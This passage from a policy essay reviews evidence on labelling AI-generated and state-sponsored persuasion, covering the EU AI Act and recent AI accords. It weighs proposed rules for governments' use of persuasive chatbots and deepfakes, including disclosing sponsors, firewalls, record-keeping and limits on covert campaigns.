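Other experiments have produced less consistent results. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of medical research, describes one in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect. By contrast, Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people tended to be more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from AI, possibly because they did not see a machine as belonging to the other side.

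Labels worked better on images than on written arguments. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels reduced belief in the implied claims of AI-generated images by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Labels probably matter more for images because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, while the quality of an argument about college athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

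### Labels that name a government

A label that names a state could affect trust in the source, belief in a particular message, or both. Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, measured the two separately. In May 2022 they showed 2,555 Americans tweets from state media, some with the small grey "state-affiliated media" tag that Twitter then used and others with a fact-check label. Participants rated the accuracy of false claims, and their trust in the source, on scales from 1 to 4:

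| What the tweets carried | Average belief in false claims | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| No tag | 1.92 | Baseline |
| Tag naming China | 1.99 | −0.03 |
| Tag naming Serbia | 1.98 | −0.01 |
| State media tag without a country | 1.92 | −0.04 |
| Fact-check label | 1.73 | −0.03 |

Only the fact-check label's effect on belief was statistically significant. People believed the claim less but trusted the source as much as before, so they would presumably have been no more sceptical of its next claim. State media tags are meant to warn people about the source itself, but most people in the experiment did not notice them. At most 31% of those shown one correctly recalled which kind of label they had seen. Twitter dropped the tags in April 2023.

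An earlier study suggests that labels work better when they are more prominent. Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, showed Americans real YouTube videos from Russia's RT. One accused the American media of inventing stories about Russian interference in the 2020 election. Without a label, this video lowered trust in mainstream news outlets by about 5%. YouTube's notice below the video, which said the Russian government funded RT, reduced this effect somewhat. When the researchers put the same words on the screen before and after the video, viewers' trust was no different from that of people who had watched a film about birdwatching.

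The label did not correct any claims in the video, so viewers must have relied on what they already thought about Russia. But the researchers mainly compared each group with the birdwatching group, which is weaker evidence than comparing labelled and unlabelled videos directly. Even among viewers shown the label, only 64% knew afterwards that RT was state-funded.

Naming the government behind a post may even help some sponsors. Betzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Tao and Horiuchi in which tags naming democracies made posts seem more accurate, while tags naming authoritarian countries had no effect. If that holds generally, being open about government backing would harm the BBC's credibility less than RT's.

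A label can also limit a message's reach without changing how persuasive it is, because people who see the label may share the message less. *Russian Propaganda Hits its Mark* describes an experiment with real Russian propaganda in which naming the source made some groups of Americans less willing to "like" it. IREX, a non-profit whose media literacy video was part of the same experiment, reports that the label also made strongly partisan people less likely to share the material.

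### When the sponsor really is a government

Few experiments use a government's own messages, but *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025) did, in 19 countries on six continents. Some participants watched four videos from Chinese state media, others watched four from American government-funded media, and a control group watched nature films. According to Domino Theory's *Chinese messaging more effective than America's*, the American videos came from Voice of America, Radio Free Europe and similar broadcasters.

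In the control group, 16% preferred China's political system to the American one, compared with 54% of those who had watched the Chinese videos, according to The Diplomat (2024). The American videos increased preference for the American system by only 8 percentage points. CSIS's *Chinese state media abroad more effective than expected* suggests this may be because most people already preferred it.

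A 38-point difference is very large, but participants had just watched four videos they might never have chosen, with no opposing view. The experiment is better evidence that state media can persuade a captive audience than that China's broadcasts are changing world opinion. It also compared different videos, rather than the same videos with and without the sponsor's name, so it cannot isolate the effect of disclosing the sponsor.

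Disclosure research needs to consider whether people see AI persuasion as legitimate, as well as whether it changes their attitudes. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most studies of AI persuasion leave legitimacy aside. Someone might find an argument convincing and still resent the government that used a chatbot to deliver it. The Cold War exposures did much of their damage because people were angrier about the secrecy than about anything the magazines had printed.

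None of these experiments told people that a foreign government was paying for the chatbot they were talking to. A direct test would give everyone the same conversation, make it unmistakably clear to a random half which ministry was paying for it, and measure everyone's opinions and trust in that government. Repeating the questions months later would show whether people remembered the argument after forgetting who had made it.

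## What rules states should follow when they use persuasive AI

The newest AI rules mostly require organisations to disclose that a machine produced a message. They rarely require a government to disclose that it paid for one, although hidden payment caused the 1967 scandal. Evidence from the Cold War and recent experiments supports some stricter rules for states well, but others only weakly.

### What already applies

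The most detailed AI law is the European Union's AI Act. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) exclude "lawful persuasion" from the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means.

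A chatbot with a secret government sponsor might well count as deceptive, but a regulator would also have to connect it to changed behaviour and serious harm. A campaign to frighten people away from a vaccine could meet that test. The test would be much harder to apply to a campaign that shifted an election by half a point, even if that shift decided the result.

The EU AI Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Companies that provide AI systems must tell users they are dealing with a machine, and must mark generated content so that others can detect it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes, which are realistic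 AI-made images, audio or video of real people, places or events. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

These duties apply no matter who is trying to persuade whom. The law firm Paul Weiss writes that the transparency article "does not restrict what AI can be used for".

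The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private contractor. The justification for defence, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, is that public international law is the better framework. For propaganda, that means relying on treaties and UN texts that restrained hardly anyone during the Cold War. The limits of the exemption are also unclear, according to a Verfassungsblog article, because national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security.

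A few invented cases show what the Act leaves out. Other laws, such as those on political advertising, may require more.

| Invented case | Must the public learn that AI was involved? | Must it learn which government was responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign ministry runs a public chatbot | Yes | No |
| Its contractor publishes an AI-written article about an election, with no human review | Yes | No |
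| A human editor reviews the same article and takes responsibility for it | Probably not | No |
| An intelligence service makes a deepfake with a system it uses only for national security | No | No |

The third case describes a normal newsroom, including the Russian state newsrooms that used Claude as a sub-editor.

#### Developers and their own governments

OpenAI and Anthropic ban accounts that they link to influence operations, but these bans probably do not restrain the US government. A company can agree to different terms with a government than it sets for the public. In May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). These agreements do not show that the military uses the systems for propaganda. But company investigators found the Russian and Iranian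 cases by examining suspicious accounts, and they are unlikely to have the same access to activity on a classified network.

#### The accord and the compact

Neither of the most prominent recent initiatives fills the gap. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the risks as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems on their own, but does not list persuasion. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."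 It also applies to the companies that build models, not to the government agencies that use them.

Britain wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI that is a force for good and "kept out of the hands of bad actors". The last aim could cover persuasion, but governments may not apply it to their own campaigns because they rarely think of themselves as bad actors.

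The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had asked the Trump administration for a much stronger measure, a ban on models with superhuman powers of persuasion. Such a ban would be hard to apply now because whether a model counts as superhuman depends on the test. AI lost its lead over elite debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. A strict ban could also catch general-purpose models that people mostly use for other things. Rules for the governments that use such models avoid these problems.

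### Seven candidate rules

#### Name the state sponsor

Radio Free Europe kept most of its Polish audience after Congress began to fund it openly. This suggests that a government can disclose its sponsorship and keep its audience, at least where the alternative is censored news. The evidence that disclosure protects the audience is weaker, because people often miss labels that aren't prominent. Nobody has tested a chatbot openly run by a foreign ministry.

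A user can copy a chatbot's answer into a post in seconds without including the sponsor's name. Users can also ask a chatbot who funds it, which radio listeners could not do during a broadcast. A good rule would therefore require the chatbot to name the government that funds it at the start of a conversation, again when the conversation turns to that government's interests, and whenever the user asks.

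The EU's hidden marks could also carry the sponsor's name, but the trade publication PPC Land reports that the Commission's guidelines treat the mark as a record of how content was made, not who made it. Under the guidelines, providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. This makes sense because a mark that identified every author would help secret police, but a mark that identified only government agencies would not put private authors at risk.

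#### Never secretly persuade one's own public

Of these rules, limits on domestic persuasion have the strongest support from the Cold War evidence, because the American limits were enforceable and mostly held for decades. This is better evidence that such limits are workable than of how much harm they prevented.

Rules on state propaganda have always been weakest when material a government aims abroad reaches its own citizens. The CIA accepted this "fallout", and the current American ban on domestic propaganda still depends on whether the government intended to influence Americans. RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) describes a Pentagon adviser whose duties include managing the risk that Americans see material meant for foreigners.

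That job is now much harder. *Mechanized Propaganda* (Brad N., 2026), an essay for military practitioners, argues that tools built for foreign influence inevitably affect debate at home because everyone uses the same platforms. The essay provides no measurements, but its reasoning is sound for any campaign in a widely spoken language. Developers may also train AI models on text that a government planted abroad, and that government's own citizens could then read its claims in a chatbot's answers, with no sign of where they came from.

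If a state's own citizens are nearly certain to see the messages it aims abroad, a ban on intentionally targeting them permits almost all of those messages. A better rule would require an agency to either name itself as the source or not publish whenever it could foresee that many of its own citizens would see the message.

#### Do not use unwitting journalists, scholars or civic groups

The jailing of an editor in Uganda and the firebombing of another editor's house in Japan show that an intelligence service's secrecy can put other people in danger. Although the evidence for this rule comes from individual cases, it is strong because the harm was serious and people who do not know about a sponsor cannot protect themselves. The American versions of the rule did not protect foreigners.

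AI removes some of the temptation to deceive real people, because a state can now invent a journalist instead of deceiving a real one. But the Russian operators of the Social Research Center still wanted real researchers, and the Iranian operators needed real editors to accept their articles. AI also makes it easy to exploit people who take no part in a campaign. The Burke Institute listed experts who had never heard of it, and an exiled opposition group used Claude to chat with an activist's contacts.

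The rule should therefore cover foreigners as well as citizens, and anyone whose name, face or friendships an operation uses. It can still allow a government to fund a newspaper in a dictatorship and keep the editor's name private, as long as the editor knows where the money comes from.

#### Keep officials out of a state-funded chatbot's answers

A government that openly funds a chatbot could still slant everything the chatbot tells people. The nearest precedent for preventing this is Voice of America's editorial firewall, which is meant to keep officials from interfering in its journalism. This precedent only suggests that a firewall would work for a chatbot. Courts have enforced Voice of America's firewall, yet officials still shut down most of the station's language services. Too little supervision is also a risk, as Radio Free Europe's Hungarian broadcasts in 1956 showed.

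An official can slant every answer a chatbot gives at once with a single hidden instruction. To slant a newsroom, the official would have to give orders to many people, some of whom may refuse or talk to a reporter.

A firewall for a chatbot would need to cover its instructions and its training. The operator could publish the standing instructions and log each change with the name of the person who ordered it, and an independent board could approve the changes. Outsiders should ask the chatbot the same political questions in every language it offers, since researchers have found that models favour some governments more in some languages than in others. The firewall would keep ministers from deciding which sources the chatbot relies on, but someone would still have to decide, so the chatbot would not be neutral.

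#### Do not fabricate

The Soviet AIDS story shows how widely a lie can spread. But in experiments, inventing information did not make chatbots more persuasive. This supports a rule that states should tell the truth, because it suggests they would lose little persuasive power by following it.

Cold War forgers knew they were lying, but a language model can produce falsehoods that nobody asked for. Two figures from the persuasion experiments allow a rough estimate of how many. If a chatbot makes 37 factual claims in a conversation and 19% are inaccurate, it makes about seven false claims. Over 10,000 conversations, that is roughly 70,000, far more than editors could correct by hand.

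A ban on deliberate lies would miss nearly all the false claims made by a government's chatbot. The 1936 broadcasting convention was stricter and also covered statements that the broadcaster should have known were false. Applied to AI, this standard would require a government to test its chatbot before release, keep checking samples of its conversations and withdraw it if too many of its claims turned out to be wrong.

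Clearly labelled deepfakes are a harder case. *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* (Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, 2024) suggests that democracies might use them to teach people how easy forgery is, or to illustrate reports of atrocities. Using them for teaching seems harmless, but illustrating atrocities is risky because people may share the video without its label, and a regime could then point to the fake to discredit the real witnesses.

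#### Keep records, notify legislators and declassify later

Historians can explain how the CIA ran the Congress for Cultural Freedom because the agency kept files. This supports keeping records, but only as a way to learn from operations afterwards. There is weaker evidence that telling legislators in private restrains anyone, because Congress took over Radio Free Europe's funding only after Senator Case had raised an open secret in public.

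Declassification also came too late to affect the people responsible. Most of Warner's 1999 study stayed secret until 2023. A fixed release date would be more useful than a general promise of openness.

AI could make records of state persuasion campaigns much better. An agency can automatically save every instruction, every answer and each version of the model, whereas a Cold War case officer might have left only a memo. If the agency openly sponsors a chatbot, it could also offer access to a random half of the people who volunteer and compare their opinions with those of the other half. Legislators would then have more reliable evidence of the chatbot's effects than the sponsor's own claims. The logs would need strong protection, however, because a complete record of who talked to a foreign government's chatbot could put those people in danger.

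According to RAND, some flexible contracts the government can use to buy persuasive AI are exempt from several federal reporting requirements, which can reduce transparency. RAND also found that the people who would run influence operations were unsure what they were authorized to do. Legislators should therefore be able to learn about these operations without relying on a contractor's account.

#### Have developers publish cases involving any government

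The people who exposed Cold War operations often stood to gain from embarrassing the sponsor, whereas an AI company may stand to lose if the sponsor is a large customer. The evidence only suggests that publication would change governments' conduct, since an AI company has little to withhold except its product.

Developers can report operations far sooner than journalists or historians can. To make the reports fair, each company could announce in advance how strong the evidence and how large the operation must be before it publishes, and apply the same threshold to every country. It could also state how many cases it held back at a government's request. An outside auditor could check these numbers without publishing users' conversations. Even then, nobody would be reporting on models that governments run on their own machines.

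### Should democracies ever persuade in secret?

Quite apart from whether it is wrong to deceive people, hiding the sponsor helps a government only if

extra gain from secrecy > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose an open campaign would be worth 3 units to a government and a secret one 5, so secrecy adds 2. If exposure would lose the government 4 units and the chance of exposure is 60%, the expected loss is 2.4. That is more than secrecy adds, so the government should act openly. If the chance is 40%, the expected loss is 1.6, and the secret campaign is the better choice.

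The historical record gives no firm figure for any of these quantities. Open election interventions did better than secret ones in Levin's data, but they also tended to be larger. The student association survived exposure better than the Congress for Cultural Freedom did. The chance of exposure is perhaps the hardest to estimate, because nobody can count the operations that are still hidden.

#### The case for giving it up

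Daniel Byman, a security scholar at Georgetown University, and several co-authors have studied government use of deepfakes since 2023. Most of their arguments support a complete ban, though they do not call for one. They expect the public to usually find out about a government deepfake, through fact-checkers, better detection software or an agency that boasts about its success. People may then doubt the government on unrelated matters, such as vaccines. Exposure also makes it easier for others to dismiss real evidence as fake, which is known as the "liar's dividend". A dictator could blame any damaging story, true or not, on American forgers.

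The argument also applies, though less directly, to secretly sponsored chatbots. If a chatbot makes accurate arguments and hides only its sponsor, the damage to trust might be smaller. But a democracy would still be risking its credibility for a benefit that nobody has clearly measured. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), a review of AI-driven influence operations, leaves open whether they change public opinion at all.

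The best historical objection to open funding is that secrecy once protected recipients' independence. The National Student Association could oppose the Vietnam War while taking CIA money because nobody had to defend the grant to Congress. Open funding exposes recipients to political quarrels like those that have damaged Voice of America since 2025.

This objection has force, but secrecy did not protect groups reliably. The CIA dropped the Congress for Cultural Freedom's American branch when its quarrels became a risk to the agency. Secret money also left the student association dependent on a sponsor it could not discuss with its members. These groups were free because managers chose not to interfere, and a government can make that choice openly by giving control to an independent board. The National Endowment for Democracy has worked roughly this way since 1983. A hostile president or Congress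 can still threaten an open system, but its defenders can take the dispute to court.

#### The case for exceptions

Others think that states that abstained completely would abandon the people who most need outside information. A censor can block a website that carries a foreign ministry's name, and the police may punish people who visit it. Hostile governments also already use AI against democracies. RAND concludes that the US military needs generative AI for influence work, including to mount campaigns "where appropriate", because it would speed up planning, writing and audience analysis. The Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI* describes the aim as staying ahead of adversaries, with oversight from the top.

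RAND's brief recommends guidelines for using AI-generated material and describes AI as "a tool, not the answer". It is mainly about how to buy and organise the technology, so it should not count as evidence that covert persuasion works.

Byman and colleagues offer the most persuasive example of an exception. Suppose a hostile army is about to invade a neighbour. A deepfake that makes a general seem disloyal, seen by only a few people, might cause enough confusion to delay the attack. Lives would be at stake, and the deepfake would not mislead voters at home. Even in this case, they warn, the deception might have little strategic effect, or the enemy might respond by attacking sooner.

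Such a case offers little guidance on campaigns aimed at whole populations. A message to one general may never reach the public in the sender's own country, but a post on a global platform can reach readers there within minutes. Supporters of wider exceptions have to explain how they would keep a public campaign away from domestic audiences.

The argument about censorship also treats hiding how material gets past the censor and hiding who produced it as one kind of secrecy, though a government can do the first without the second. The CIA's book programme used ordinary publishers to disguise its parcels, and today a government could distribute an openly sponsored chatbot through software that evades blocking. In the early 1950s, listeners in Poland risked hard labour to hear stations that their government was already denouncing as American. To protect its audience, a government needs to hide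 who the users are and how the material reaches them, but it seldom needs to hide the sponsor.

Exceptions also tend to grow. The American military's fake accounts attacking China's vaccine first targeted the Philippines, a US ally where people could read a wide range of news. No argument about censorship or imminent war would have justified that campaign.

#### Who would approve an exception?

Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process*, propose that the whole US government weigh any deepfake before an agency uses it. A later version of the plan would bring together officials from the Defense, Justice, State and Treasury departments and the office that coordinates American intelligence. The group would also include someone from outside government with a security clearance, to speak for the public at home. In Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, in *Government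 Use of Deepfakes*, the authors list seven things to consider:

- how likely the deepfake is to work
- who will see it
- what harm it could do
- whether it is legal
- who the target is
- what the goal is
- whether anyone could trace it back to the government

These are sensible questions, and the outside member could notice harms that security officials tend to miss. Byman and colleagues imagine a deepfake that shows a foreign regime persecuting a minority. Members of that minority in the United States would fear for their relatives and might lobby Congress because of a lie their own government told.

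The Cold War gives reason to doubt that such a committee would often refuse an operation. The 303 Committee, another group of senior officials who met in secret, let most of the CIA projects it reviewed in 1967 continue past President Johnson's deadline. A single outside member who could not speak publicly might not change the committee's decisions much. The proposal would be stronger if that member could veto an operation or send an objection to Congress, and if every approval expired unless the committee renewed it.

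#### Does restraint depend on rivals?

A third group argues that rules are pointless unless rivals follow them too, because a state that gives up covert persuasion alone may lose influence. The Cold War offers plenty of support for this view, since international agreements did little to restrain either superpower. Moscow dropped the AIDS story because Washington could offer or withhold scientific cooperation, not because Washington had set a good example.

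But several of the candidate rules benefit the country that adopts them, whatever its rivals do. American students were better off without secret CIA funding even though the Soviet Union went on funding student fronts. A ban on secretly persuading one's own citizens protects them from their own government, and no foreign government has to agree to it. Under the inequality, a rival's campaign justifies secrecy only if it makes hiding the sponsor more useful, or makes exposure less likely or less damaging. Russian propaganda may increase the need to respond without creating a need to respond anonymously.

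Taiwan's government has a policy of answering disinformation within two hours of detecting it, with 200 words and two photographs, according to Siskind (2025), a researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. A government can reply openly in this way without a rival's cooperation. However, this is a defence and does not help a government reach people inside a closed country. The speed of the replies alone does not show how well the policy works.

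Reciprocity matters more for agreements that limit what each side does to the other. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) warns that almost any party to a conflict can now make deepfakes of its opponents' leaders, so each side has something to gain from a ban on, say, false orders to surrender or to launch an attack. But a covert chatbot on a government's own servers is harder to detect than Cold War jamming, which anyone with a radio could hear. Until states can check who made a deepfake, a government will be able to break a promise not to make them easily, and others will struggle to prove that it did. Rivals could more realistically begin with promises that outsiders can test, such as identifying the government behind each official chatbot and publishing the chatbot's instructions.
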